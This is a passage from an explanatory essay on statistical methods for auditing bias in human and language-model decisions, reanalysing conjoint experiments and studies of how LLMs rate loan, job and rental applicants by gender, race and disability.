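where x₀ is any one combination, used as a fixed point of comparison. The first bracket is an interaction: it is zero everywhere if the attribute has the same effect on every kind of candidate. The second bracket is zero everywhere if the experiment already has the right frequencies. The two AMCEs can only differ if there is both an interaction and a mismatch in frequencies, and even then the contributions of different combinations may cancel out.

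De la Cuesta and colleagues took 12 of the 13 attributes from the real legislators, separately for each party. They kept equal probabilities for the personality trait, because they considered it too subjective to code. For congressional candidates, the results were:

| Profile distribution | Effect of being a woman (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
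| Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Democratic legislators | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

For presidential candidates, the estimates stayed close to the originals with either party's distribution. The frequencies had changed just as much, but sex interacted little with the other attributes.

An equal mix of the two realistic estimates gives about +1.9 points, so the original zero was not just the two parties cancelling out. Party itself accounts for less than a fifth of the difference between the uniform estimate and the Democratic one. Using Democratic legislators' actual positions on national security raises the estimate by 1.6 points, and many other attributes make smaller contributions. Analyzing the original results separately by party would therefore have missed most of the change.

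The intervals in the last two rows understate our uncertainty about voters, because no new respondents judged realistic candidates. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a regression to Ono and Burden's data, treated the fitted model as the truth, and simulated new experiments with realistic profiles. The intervals show roughly how precise such an experiment would be, but leave out the uncertainty in the fitted model.

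Estimates directly from the existing answers are much less certain. For presidential and congressional candidates together, the effect was −2.87 points with the Republican distribution (−6.39 to 0.63) and 2.84 with the Democratic one (−0.20 to 5.87). For congressional candidates alone, the Democratic estimate was 6.17 points. This estimate uses half the data, so its interval should be about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 4 points on either side. The advantage for Democratic women is therefore probably real, but a 2-point disadvantage for Republican women could easily be due to chance.

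Legislators have already won, so they may differ from the people who run. De la Cuesta and colleagues repeated the analysis with the race, sex and experience of actual candidates and got similar estimates. They also got similar estimates under other assumptions about policy positions.

### Drawing profiles at their real frequencies

If researchers know in advance which population matters, the most direct way to build it into the test is to draw whole profiles as often as they occur in that population. De la Cuesta and colleagues call this joint population randomisation. This method requires no assumptions about interactions, but it does require data on how all the attributes occur together. It also reproduces the population's imbalances. Only about 10% of the Republican legislators were women, so the standard error would be about 65% larger than with an even split. The women's profiles would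 also differ from the men's in other ways, which the analysis would have to correct with weights.

Mixed randomisation avoids these problems by making each value of the attribute under study equally likely and drawing all the other attributes at their real frequencies. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that this is the most precise design for a single attribute if its effect doesn't depend on the rival's attributes. It seems the natural choice for an audit of one protected attribute.

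Researchers sometimes have figures for each attribute separately but not for how the attributes occur together. They can then use marginal population randomisation, which draws each attribute independently at its real frequency. A simple difference between averages gives the population AMCE as long as no interaction involves three or more attributes. That condition would fail if, for example, voters penalised only those women who were both Republican and pro-choice. De la Cuesta and colleagues added interactions between sex, party and each policy position to their model, and the estimates hardly changed.

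If the experiment is already over, researchers can still fit a regression with all two-way interactions and weight its coefficients by the real frequencies. This model-based approach produced the wider intervals above. The estimate is less precise when there are many attributes, because it adds up many uncertain interaction terms.

Auditors of AI systems can usually avoid that loss, since running the test again with realistic profiles takes little effort. A more likely problem is a lack of data on the real applicants. An employer has its own records, but an outside researcher may have to guess the mix of profiles. In that case it makes sense to report the effect under several plausible mixes.

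The effect of an attribute also depends on how much other information the profile contains. De la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Peterson, in which respondents always saw a candidate's party and a random selection of up to nine other attributes. Sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's support by 62 points when each other attribute appeared 20% of the time, and by 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Positions on abortion and government spending accounted for most of the difference, presumably because respondents guessed them from the party when the profile didn't state them. An audit with very short CVs might similarly find a larger effect of group membership than an audit of the same system with complete ones.

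### Splitting the gap between groups A and B

The hypothetical screener advances 60% of graduates in both groups, but 40% of group A's non-graduates and 30% of group B's. The AMCE of being in group B is −5 points on an even mix of graduates and non-graduates, −7 on group B's own applicants (70% non-graduates), and −3 on group A's (30% non-graduates). With graduates as the baseline, the formula gives the change from −5 to −7 as (−10 − 0) × (0.7 − 0.5) = −2.

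The screener advances 54% of group A's applicants and 39% of group B's, a gap of 15 points. To estimate how much of the gap is unequal treatment, we could calculate what share of group B's applicants would advance if the screener treated them as it treats group A. That share is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46%. On this calculation, unequal treatment accounts for 7 points (46 − 39) and differing qualifications for 8 (54 − 46).

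We could equally ask what share of group A's applicants would advance if the screener treated them as it treats group B's. That share is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51%, so by this calculation unequal treatment accounts for 3 points of the gap and differing qualifications for 12.

The two answers differ in how they assign 4 points of the gap. Those 4 points require both that non-graduates are 40 percentage points more common in group B and that the screener penalises group B's non-graduates by 10 points (0.4 × 10 = 4), so we can't use the data to assign them to one cause. The even mix in the previous section split them equally, which gave 5 and 10.

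Which figure to report depends on its purpose. The 7 points are the natural measure of harm because they are what group B's actual applicants lose. After a reform, a gap of 8 points remains if the employer treats everyone as the screener now treats group A, and 12 points if it applies the stricter treatment of group B to everyone.

### Testing for any effect at all

An AMCE near zero with a narrow interval shows that the attribute's effect is small *on average*, but it doesn't show that the decision-maker ignores the attribute. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, criticise Ono and Burden, among others, for drawing that kind of conclusion.

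Ham and colleagues instead use a conditional randomisation test to check whether the attribute affects the decision in any way, for any combination of the other attributes. To use the test, the researcher must know how the computer assigned the attribute.

Suppose an auditor tests the variant of the screener whose AMCE is zero because it favours group B by 10 points among graduates and penalises it by 10 among non-graduates. The auditor sends it 1,000 profiles for each of the four combinations of group and degree, then computes a statistic that will be large if group matters anywhere, such as the sum of the squared gaps among graduates and non-graduates. Here it is about 10² + 10² = 200. The auditor then leaves the degrees and decisions as they are, assigns new group labels at random in the same way as before, and computes the statistic again. The new labels can't have influenced the decisions,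 so any gaps between them come from chance. These gaps would typically be about 2 points, giving a statistic of around 10.

The auditor repeats this, say, 1,999 times. The p-value is the share of all 2,000 statistics, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. In this example it would almost certainly be 1 in 2,000.

If the screener ignores group, the original labels are another random draw, so a p-value of 5% or less will occur at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any statistic. A poorly chosen statistic makes the test more likely to miss a real effect, but it doesn't produce extra false positives.

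With 13 attributes, there are too many combinations to compare one by one. Ham and colleagues fit a regression that shrinks weak interactions towards zero, then add up the squared main effects and interactions that involve the candidate's gender. For congressional candidates in Ono and Burden's data, this test gave a p-value of about 0.03, while the ordinary test of the AMCE gave about 0.9.

This comparison somewhat overstates the new test's advantage. Ham and colleagues had used the answers about presidential candidates to find the attribute that interacts most with sex, which was party, and gave that interaction extra weight. An ordinary test that includes the interaction with party gives a p-value of 0.40. The largest interactions they found also involved the respondent's own party and interest in politics, so part of the result may reflect differences between voters, with some favouring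 women and others men. A p-value of 0.03 is modest evidence that sex matters in congressional elections. It fits the reanalysis by de la Cuesta and colleagues, but both analyses use the same answers.

In Ham and colleagues' simulations with 3,000 respondents, the test was about 20 percentage points more likely than the AMCE test to detect an effect when interactions explained around 30% of the variation, but about 3 points less likely when there were no interactions. It doesn't measure the size or direction of an effect, so it supplements the AMCE. A high p-value still doesn't prove that the system ignores the attribute.

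### What the average is good for

Critics have also objected that an AMCE can contradict the majority's preference, because it reflects the strength of preferences as well as their direction. The political scientists who introduced the AMCE defend this property, arguing that the strength of preferences matters in real elections. Suppose most voters would prefer a right-handed candidate if the two candidates were otherwise identical. Real candidates differ in more important ways, so this preference would hardly ever change a vote. The AMCE of handedness would be close to zero, which seems like the right answer for someone studying elections.

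They mainly argue that the AMCE has a clear meaning, the average change in a candidate's expected share of the vote when an attribute changes. This is true whatever voters prefer and however the attributes interact, provided that voters and candidates occur at the same frequencies as in the experiment. Of the 82 recent articles on voting that they reviewed, 87% studied vote shares or the equivalent for individual voters. They concede that the AMCE measures neither the chance of winning nor the share of voters who prefer an attribute. That share is practically impossible to estimate from a typical conjoint experiment because each person answers too few questions.

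This is a good answer to the objection that the AMCE can contradict the majority. But it doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic profiles, because the result only applies to elections with the same mix of candidates. The AMCE's defenders themselves advise researchers to match the profiles to the population they want to study.

In an audit, the share of applicants who advance corresponds to a candidate's vote share. The AMCE of −7 points for group B's actual applicants means that 7 fewer in every 100 of them get an interview because of unequal treatment. But a candidate can make up for lost votes with votes from other people, whereas a rejected applicant gains nothing when the system favours someone else from the same group. An audit for disparate treatment should therefore also report the effect separately for different kinds of applicants, such as graduates and non-graduates.

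## Loan, job and rental applications: a complete factorial test of 18 language models

Ono and Burden's design allowed almost ten million profiles, so their respondents could judge only a tiny sample. Five attributes with two values each give only 2⁵ = 32 profiles, so an auditor can test them all. Chupilkin (2026) did this in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*. The attributes were gender, race (Black or White), education (with or without an undergraduate degree), age and citizenship. Each of 18 models from 12 developers rated every profile from 0 to 100, ten times in each of three settings (credit, job and rental applications). This gives 32 × 10 × 3 × 18 = 17,280 ratings.

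In the credit setting, all 32 profiles state the same financial circumstances. The job applicants likewise all have the same occupational background.

The AMCE of race in one setting is the average rating of the 16 Black profiles minus the average rating of the 16 White profiles. Each average covers 2,880 ratings.

Averaged over the models, women, Black applicants and degree holders received higher ratings in all three settings. The race result is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers, but it fits *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in which only one of 14 models favoured white-sounding names. If a lender or employer acted on the race or gender preferences, that would still be disparate treatment, whichever group they favoured. A preference for degree holders is different because education isn't a protected attribute.

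Chupilkin also sorted the profiles into eight groups by gender, race and education, averaging over age and citizenship. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating in every setting, and Black women with degrees had the highest.

| Setting | White men without degrees | Black women with degrees | Gap | Sum of the three separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 75.87 | 78.81 | 2.94 | 3.01 |
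| Hiring | 92.71 | 96.37 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Rental | 86.62 | 90.18 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The last column adds the AMCEs of being a woman, being Black and having a degree. They average about 1 point each in credit and 1.2 in hiring and rental.

### Is the combination worse than its parts?

White men without degrees would come last even if the models didn't penalize that particular combination of attributes, as the study's title suggests they do. Suppose a model adds one point for being a woman, one for being Black and one for having a degree, whatever the applicant's other attributes. Black women with degrees get all three points, while White men without degrees get none and so have the lowest average.

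The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, the idea that people with several disadvantaged identities face something that the separate identities don't explain. She described the experience of Black women as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many audits of language models use a weaker criterion and report a combination of identities if it does worse than each identity alone. When there is a single score, any two disadvantages meet this criterion just by adding up.

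Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets in which the effects of different identities added together without interacting. Each dataset had 738 pairs of identities, such as transgender and working class. The weaker criterion, combined with a common significance test, flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset, all of them false positives.

Additive disadvantages still matter to the people who have them. In the credit setting, a White man without a degree loses about 3 points compared with a Black woman who has one, whether or not the three effects interact. Chupilkin is right that broad categories such as "men" or "White applicants" can hide the group with the lowest ratings. But if the effects only add up, ranking the eight groups adds no information beyond the three AMCEs.

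### Why the gap can't settle it

The sums in the table are within 0.07 points of the actual gaps. But this comparison can't detect an interaction between two attributes, so the close match is much weaker evidence than it seems that the effects simply add up.

An interaction between race and gender raises the ratings of two of the four race-gender groups and lowers those of the other two, relative to the additive prediction. It always moves the ratings of Black women and White men in the same direction and by the same amount, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's rating from the other's. The same happens with race and education, and with gender and education.

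Results from an older audit show how misleading this can be. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. Names signalled gender and race. Women scored 0.452 points higher than men on average, and Black applicants 0.074 points lower than White ones. We can add up these effects and compare the result with each group's actual difference from White men:

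| Group | Sum of the separate effects | Actual difference from White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| Black men | −0.07 | −0.30 |

Being a woman added 0.68 points among Black applicants and 0.22 among White ones, an interaction of 0.46 points, which is as large as the average effect of gender. Comparing only Black women with White men would miss this interaction, because the effects appear to add up perfectly in that comparison. The p-value for race implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 for each average effect and therefore about 0.08 for the interaction, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The small average penalty for Black applicants combines a disadvantage for Black men with an advantage for Black women, which the separate effects of race and gender don't show.

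Three attributes give eight group means. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines seven effects for this design: three main effects, three two-way interactions, and one three-way interaction. Apart from rounding, the difference between the sum and the gap in Chupilkin's results reflects only the three-way interaction. This difference is −0.07 points in credit and practically zero in the other settings. To estimate the two-way interactions, we also need the other six group means.

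We can't tell from other hiring audits whether to expect an interaction between race and gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found no evidence of one. But it had only 120 scores per condition, compared with about 90,000 CVs for each of An and colleagues' four groups, so it could easily have missed an interaction as small as theirs. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), two versions of Gemini showed an interaction when rating well-qualified applicants for a human resources job, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. The paper treats these tests as exploratory, and its audit covered at least 13 model versions. Thirteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce two or more false positives about 14% of the time.

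Rahul and colleagues developed a test that handles both additivity and the large number of comparisons:

1. Fit a regression that gives each attribute value its own effect and has no interactions, then measure how far each group's average is from the prediction.
2. Create comparison datasets by keeping the predicted part of every answer and randomly flipping the sign of the remainder. This removes any interactions and preserves the separate effects.
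3. Record the largest departure from the prediction in each comparison dataset, after adjusting for the size of the groups.
4. Count a group's real departure as significant only if it exceeds 95% of those maxima.

On the artificial datasets, the new test averaged 0.09 false positives instead of 66. Rahul and colleagues then applied it to 13 open models that had rated the personality and mood of 10,000 fictitious Indians. On average, 22 of the 738 pairs (3%) interacted. The largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. Real interactions therefore exist in language models, though they seem to be uncommon. Ratings of personality may be a poor guide to ratings of loan applications.

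The test assumes that the remainders are independent, but those from ten ratings of the same profile are not. For Chupilkin's data, it would be simpler to compute each interaction separately for each model, then compare its average with its variation across the 18 models.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

White men without degrees average 92.71 out of 100 in the hiring setting, so no other group could have averaged more than 7.29 points above them.

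An upper limit can also create interactions. Suppose a man without a degree gets 96, and that being a woman and having a degree would each add 3 points if the scale had no limit. A woman without a degree and a man with one both get 99. A woman with a degree would get 102 without the limit, but gets the maximum of 100. A degree therefore adds 3 points for a man and 1 point for a woman, an interaction of −2 that comes entirely from the scale. The average effect of a degree also falls from 3 points to 2. The limit could also hide a real interaction. If the model would otherwise have given women with degrees another 5 points, their score would still be 100.

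In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) simulated experiments with this problem. In designs with two crossed attributes, the limit kept standard methods from detecting main effects and interactions. Rounding causes a similar problem. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers, which contained no interactions, to four or five categories, about 3 of the 738 pairs departed detectably from additivity.

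It is also hard to say whether 3.66 points in hiring is a larger effect than 2.94 points in credit. *Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) shows that ratings can vary less when their average is closer to the end of the scale. The paper gives the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 as √(m(100 − m)), where m is the average. That is 43 points for the lowest group in credit and 19 points for the highest group in hiring. A gap of 3 points may therefore be small relative to the variation in one setting and large in another.

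Language models often give ratings near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models grade texts and found inflated scores with frequent ties. An auditor could reduce the problem by first testing several job applicant profiles and choosing weaker ones that score nearer the middle of the scale.

### One applicant, 18 models

The credit results come from a single set of financial circumstances, and repeated ratings can't show what would happen with others. A model might favour Black applicants with good finances and penalise those with poor finances, and this design would reveal at most one of these effects. Chupilkin could have covered a range of applicants with the same number of requests by having each model rate every profile once with each of ten different financial records.

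The published averages also give all 18 models equal weight, regardless of how widely people use each one. Developers with more than one model in the test therefore count for more. A lender would probably use just one model, so an applicant who wants to know how a particular bank will treat them needs the result for that bank's model.

Chupilkin reports that white men without degrees had the lowest or second-lowest average in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and setting. A random ranking would put them there in 13 or 14. The 54 results aren't independent, because each model appears three times and models may have similar training data, but 46 is too many to be due to chance.

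Counting second-last place together with last place makes the pattern look more uniform than it is. If the effects of gender, race and education simply add together, White men without degrees rise from last to second-last when a model reverses the weakest of the three preferences. Many of the 46 combinations could therefore involve a model favouring men, White applicants or people without degrees. In the other eight, a model must have reversed a stronger preference or more than one, unless the ranking reflects an interaction or random variation.

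Results for individual models need more caution than the averages. Five effects for each of 18 models in three settings make 270 estimates, and Chupilkin does not correct for multiple comparisons. If no attribute mattered to any model, about 13 estimates would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Ordinary significance tests also don't account for choosing the lowest of eight groups after seeing the results.

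### Explicit labels

The profiles state race and gender outright, with labels such as "Black woman". This ensures that the model has the information and avoids using names, which may also suggest social class. But job applicants rarely describe themselves this way, and a label next to an otherwise identical record may make it obvious that the test is about race. A model trained to avoid discrimination might respond differently to a label than to a name.

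*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the choice of signal can change an audit's conclusions. An and colleagues used names as the signal, and GPT-3.5 scored Black men below White men. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that most of the five models they tested did the same, and that all five favoured women. With Chupilkin's explicit labels, Black applicants received higher average ratings. That study also used newer models and different applications, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the labels.

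### What one point does near a threshold

A lender has to turn ratings into approvals, and the average gap in ratings between groups doesn't determine the gap in approvals. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how well one gap predicts the other. They had ten small or now outdated models score fictitious job applicants, then simulated an employer who selects the applicants with the highest scores. Across models, jobs and groups, the correlation between the average score gap and the gap in selection rates was only 0.13. When the task was grading essays, it was 0.89. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lower for hiring because the job scores were far more skewed, with more extreme values.

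The recommended measure compares pairs of applicants from two groups. It is the share of pairs in which the model scores the first group's applicant higher, minus the share in which it scores the second group's applicant higher. Its correlation with the selection gap was 0.86 for jobs and 0.94 for essays.

If a lender uses a fixed threshold, the effect of a one-point difference in score depends on how many applicants score near that threshold. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, lowering everyone in a group by one point reduces approvals by about 4 percentage points when the threshold is at the average score, and by about half a percentage point when it is two standard deviations away.

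An and colleagues calculated this for GPT-3.5's actual scores. With a threshold of 80, which about 35% of all applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men, although their average score was only 0.3 points lower. At that ratio, a one-point difference in average score would change the chance of passing by roughly 5 percentage points. But the ratio isn't constant, since White women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than White men with an average score only 0.22 points higher.

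One reason is that language models tend to give round numbers. Most of GPT-3.5's scores were multiples of five, and *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern in other models scoring from 0 to 100. An average gap of one point may therefore mean that most applicants get the same score and a few lose five points.

Suppose a model scores every applicant in group A at 80. It scores otherwise identical applicants in group B at 80 in four cases out of five and 75 in the fifth, for an average of 79. A lender that requires 80 would approve everyone in group A but reject a fifth of group B, while a lender that requires 75 would approve everyone. The gap between the average scores is one point in both cases, so an auditor should report approval rates at the lender's own threshold, or at several plausible ones if the lender won't disclose it.

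## Choosing between two candidates in 177 occupations: group effects beside qualifications

Chupilkin's job applicants all had the same occupational background, so their ratings can't be used to compare the effect of gender with that of a year's experience. Employers usually choose between people who differ in both gender and experience. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 language models choose between such candidates in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment.

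The researchers built the candidates from O\*NET, a public US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's usual education and work experience, the technology skills in demand and the five most important general skills. They drew 100 candidates per occupation from these figures, choosing each attribute independently, and used GPT-4o to help turn the results into CVs. They then made eight versions of each CV, one for every combination of gender, race (Black or White) and disability, and stated these characteristics explicitly in a short block of text.

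This gave 800 CVs per occupation. The researchers drew 400 random pairs per occupation, never pairing two versions of the same CV, for a total of 70,800 pairs across the 177 occupations. Each model received the job requirements and the two CVs in random order, and had to answer "1" or "2".

Nine of the 29 were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other 20 had also gone through post-training, which uses curated examples and feedback to teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Wang and colleagues call these models instruction-tuned and the extra training "alignment". The 20 include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer versions.

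### Reading one coefficient

The two candidates in a pair can differ in gender, race, disability and five qualifications at once. Wang and colleagues separate the effects with a logistic regression on the differences within each pair:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(woman_A − woman_B) + β₂(Black_A − Black_B) + β₃(disabled_A − disabled_B) + δ·(qualifications_A − qualifications_B) + λ·(position_A − position_B)

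P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the model picks candidate A or candidate B. The variable woman_A is 1 if A is a woman and 0 if A is a man, so the first term is zero when both candidates have the same gender. δ is a set of five weights, one each for education, experience, grade average, technology skills and general skills. The last term allows for a preference for the first or second CV, which was negligible.

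For the instruction-tuned models, β₁ is +0.119. If a woman and a man are equal in everything else, the other terms are zero and P(A)/P(B) = e^0.119 = 1.13, so the models pick the woman about 53% of the time and the man 47%.

The same regression gives a year of education a weight of 0.122 and a year of work experience a weight of 0.522. A man would therefore be almost exactly level with the woman if he had one more year of education, but he could also draw level with less than three more months of experience. The effect sounds large when expressed in years of education because the models gave education little weight.

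| Group | Coefficient | Choices out of 100 against an equal from the other group | Same effect in education | Same effect in experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.119 | 53 | 12 months | 2.7 months |
| Black candidates | +0.079 | 52 | 8 months | 1.8 months |
| Disabled candidates | −0.066 | 48 | 7 months | 1.5 months |

The effect of a logit coefficient on the choice depends on how evenly matched the candidates are, so the coefficient can't be read as an AMCE in percentage points. If a woman has a 10% chance of being chosen over a better-qualified man, that figure includes the +0.119 for being a woman. Without it, her chance would be about 9%. Group membership changes the most decisions when the candidates are nearly equal.

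The signs of the coefficients are more certain than their sizes. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two machine-learning methods that don't assume a particular formula. The coefficient for women was 0.138 with the first method and 0.076 with the second, and the coefficient for disabled candidates was −0.100 with the first and −0.052 with the second.

### Which groups gained and lost

Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a preference for women, who were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ten of 13 models favoured female names.

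Some models favoured disabled candidates, but the average effect was a penalty. Every CV stated whether the candidate reported a disability, whereas many real applicants don't mention the subject. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) included candidates who chose not to disclose. All its models preferred candidates without a disability, but Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred non-disclosers to disabled candidates, while GPT-4o mini preferred disabled candidates to non-disclosers. A disabled applicant therefore can't count on non-disclosure to avoid the penalty. When asked for reasons, the models often assumed that a disabled person would need accommodations or have limitations at work, though a model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice.

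Wang and colleagues also tested whether the three group effects interact, and found no significant pairwise interactions. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test would probably have detected an interaction of 0.04, which is about one choice in 100 between evenly matched candidates. For the average model, the effects of being a woman, Black and disabled therefore roughly add together, though interactions in opposite directions in different models could have cancelled out.

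Women had a larger advantage in better-paid occupations. The disability penalty was larger in occupations with more disabled workers, ranging from about −0.04 in those with the fewest to −0.10 in those with the most. Base models favoured women mainly in occupations that employ many women, whereas instruction-tuned models favoured them across a much wider range of occupations.

### Are the models fairer than human employers?

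Wang and colleagues compare their results with a large meta-analysis of correspondence audits. In those audits, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive replies than white ones, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, and women received 4% more than men. The corresponding averages across the instruction-tuned models were 9% more for Black candidates, 6% fewer for disabled ones and 13% more for women. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models reverse the direction of racial discrimination, greatly reduce the disability penalty and amplify the advantage for women.

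The human and AI figures measure different things. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), the working version of that meta-analysis, defines the discrimination ratio as one group's callback rate divided by the other's. An employer can call back both applicants or neither. Wang and colleagues' models had to choose exactly one, so raising women's share from 50 choices in 100 to 53 also lowers men's to 47, and the gap between 53 and 47 counts as "13% more". Changing one candidate from a man to a woman, against an equally qualified male rival, would raise that candidate's chance of being chosen from 50% to 53%, an increase of 6%.

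The callback ratio also depends on how many people the employer calls back. Suppose employers score applicants, the scores are normally distributed, and the top 10% of white applicants get a callback. A ratio of 0.68 means 6.8% of Black applicants get one, which implies a penalty of 0.21 standard deviations. Employers with the same penalty who call back half of white applicants would have a ratio of 0.83. If they had to choose one person from each Black–white pair, they would pick the Black applicant 44 times in 100 and the white applicant 56 times, a ratio of 0.79.

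The same calculation converts the human disability ratio of 0.59 to about 42 choices in 100, compared with 48 for the models. On these assumptions, the human penalty is about five times the models' penalty on the log scale, rather than nine times.

A forced choice can also exaggerate discrimination. An employer who uses race only to break ties might call back both applicants when they are equally good, and a correspondence audit would detect no discrimination. If the same employer had to choose one of them, they would always choose the applicant of the preferred race.

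The comparison between models and humans also depends on which human studies are used. The meta-analysis covers many countries, and Lippens and colleagues found that results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. In 2021, they estimated that disabled applicants received 44% fewer positive replies, with a 95% interval from 10% to 65%. Wang and colleagues also list some American results, which are closer to the models'. One experiment found 26% fewer expressions of interest in disabled applicants, and Kline and colleagues found a racial gap of about 9%. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) found that racial discrimination was about 15% greater in hiring than in renting, or 7% after a correction for publication bias.

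For race, it seems solid that the human and model effects run in opposite directions, since the human studies find a disadvantage for Black applicants and nearly all the instruction-tuned models show an advantage. But human employers usually had to infer race from a name, while the models read it in a label. To compare the two properly, researchers would have to give recruiters and models the same pairs of CVs and the same instructions.

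### Before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions to find out where the group effects come from. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

But the weights on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%. The table shows the coefficients for these ten pairs, so the last column differs slightly from the results for all 20 instruction-tuned models.

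| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +0.026 | +0.126 |
| Being Black | +0.019 | +0.096 |
| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.399 |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | +0.142 | +0.496 |
| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 |
| General skills (one standard deviation) | +0.074 | +0.304 |

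The base models chose almost at random, with very little influence from the CVs, so they couldn't discriminate much, whatever prejudices their training text contained. Post-training taught the models to do the task, so nearly everything in the CV mattered more. Logit coefficients grow when a decision-maker becomes more consistent, as with Mao and Zhao's estimates for immigrants.

It therefore makes sense to measure the group effects against qualifications. Being a woman helped a candidate as much as 3.3 months of experience did in the base models, and as much as 3.8 months did after post-training. The advantage for Black candidates rose from 2.4 months to 2.9. The disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6, but it grew between otherwise equal candidates. In those pairs, the models picked the disabled candidate 49 times in 100 before post-training and 48 times after. Saying that post-training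 "amplifies" the group effects is correct for equal candidates, but misleading about how much group membership matters compared with qualifications.

An independent test supports this reading. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models and their base versions choose between two profiles in 76 occupations. Only one of the ten, the larger Olmo 3, was also in Wang and colleagues' sample. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation dates signalled age. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% after, while race, gender and age together explained 1.5% before and 1.6% after.

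Bone and colleagues found that post-training moved choices towards Black candidates by about 1.5 percentage points and towards women by 1.1. Two base models had disadvantaged Black candidates by about 7 points, and post-training almost entirely removed that disadvantage. Without those two models, the shift towards Black candidates was close to zero. Excluding one outlier reduced the shift towards women to 0.5 points, which was still statistically significant.

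Post-training most consistently changed how the models treated older candidates, a group that Wang and colleagues didn't study. In eight of the ten models, it moved choices away from candidates over 45 and towards those under 35, and the average shift was 3.6 points. Human employers also disfavour older applicants, who received about 40% fewer positive replies in Lippens and colleagues' meta-analysis. For the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also most improved how well the models matched candidates' qualifications to the job.

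Post-training also made the models agree more with each other. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. The share of candidates excluded was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Most of the increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications, but the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model may therefore have less chance elsewhere.

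### Looking for a cause in the training data

Post-training ranges from teaching models to follow instructions to teaching them to refuse harmful requests, so comparing base and tuned models can't show which part produced the group effects. Wang and colleagues looked for clues in Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. They used language models to classify 110,295 safety examples, about 5% of one post-training dataset. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the classifications.

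Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer about disability than about gender and 40% fewer about disability than about race. Wang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance helps explain why post-training benefits women and Black candidates but not disabled ones.

They also recorded how changing one candidate's label, for example to "disabled", moved the model's internal state towards choosing or rejecting that candidate at each layer of the network. At the last layer of the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted this effect by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was also positive (+0.049), but still the smallest of the three.

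This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on a comparison of only three groups, and disability differs from race and gender in many ways. For instance, disability can affect what a person can do in a particular job, and American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for it. A better test would be to add examples about disability to the training data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

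### When the same qualification counts differently

The group effects so far have been fixed bonuses or penalties, but a model can also give the same qualification more weight for one group than for another. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this, an extra standard deviation of general skills added 0.19 to the log odds for a white man without a disability. It added a further 0.13 if the candidate was a woman, 0.12 if Black and 0.14 if disabled.

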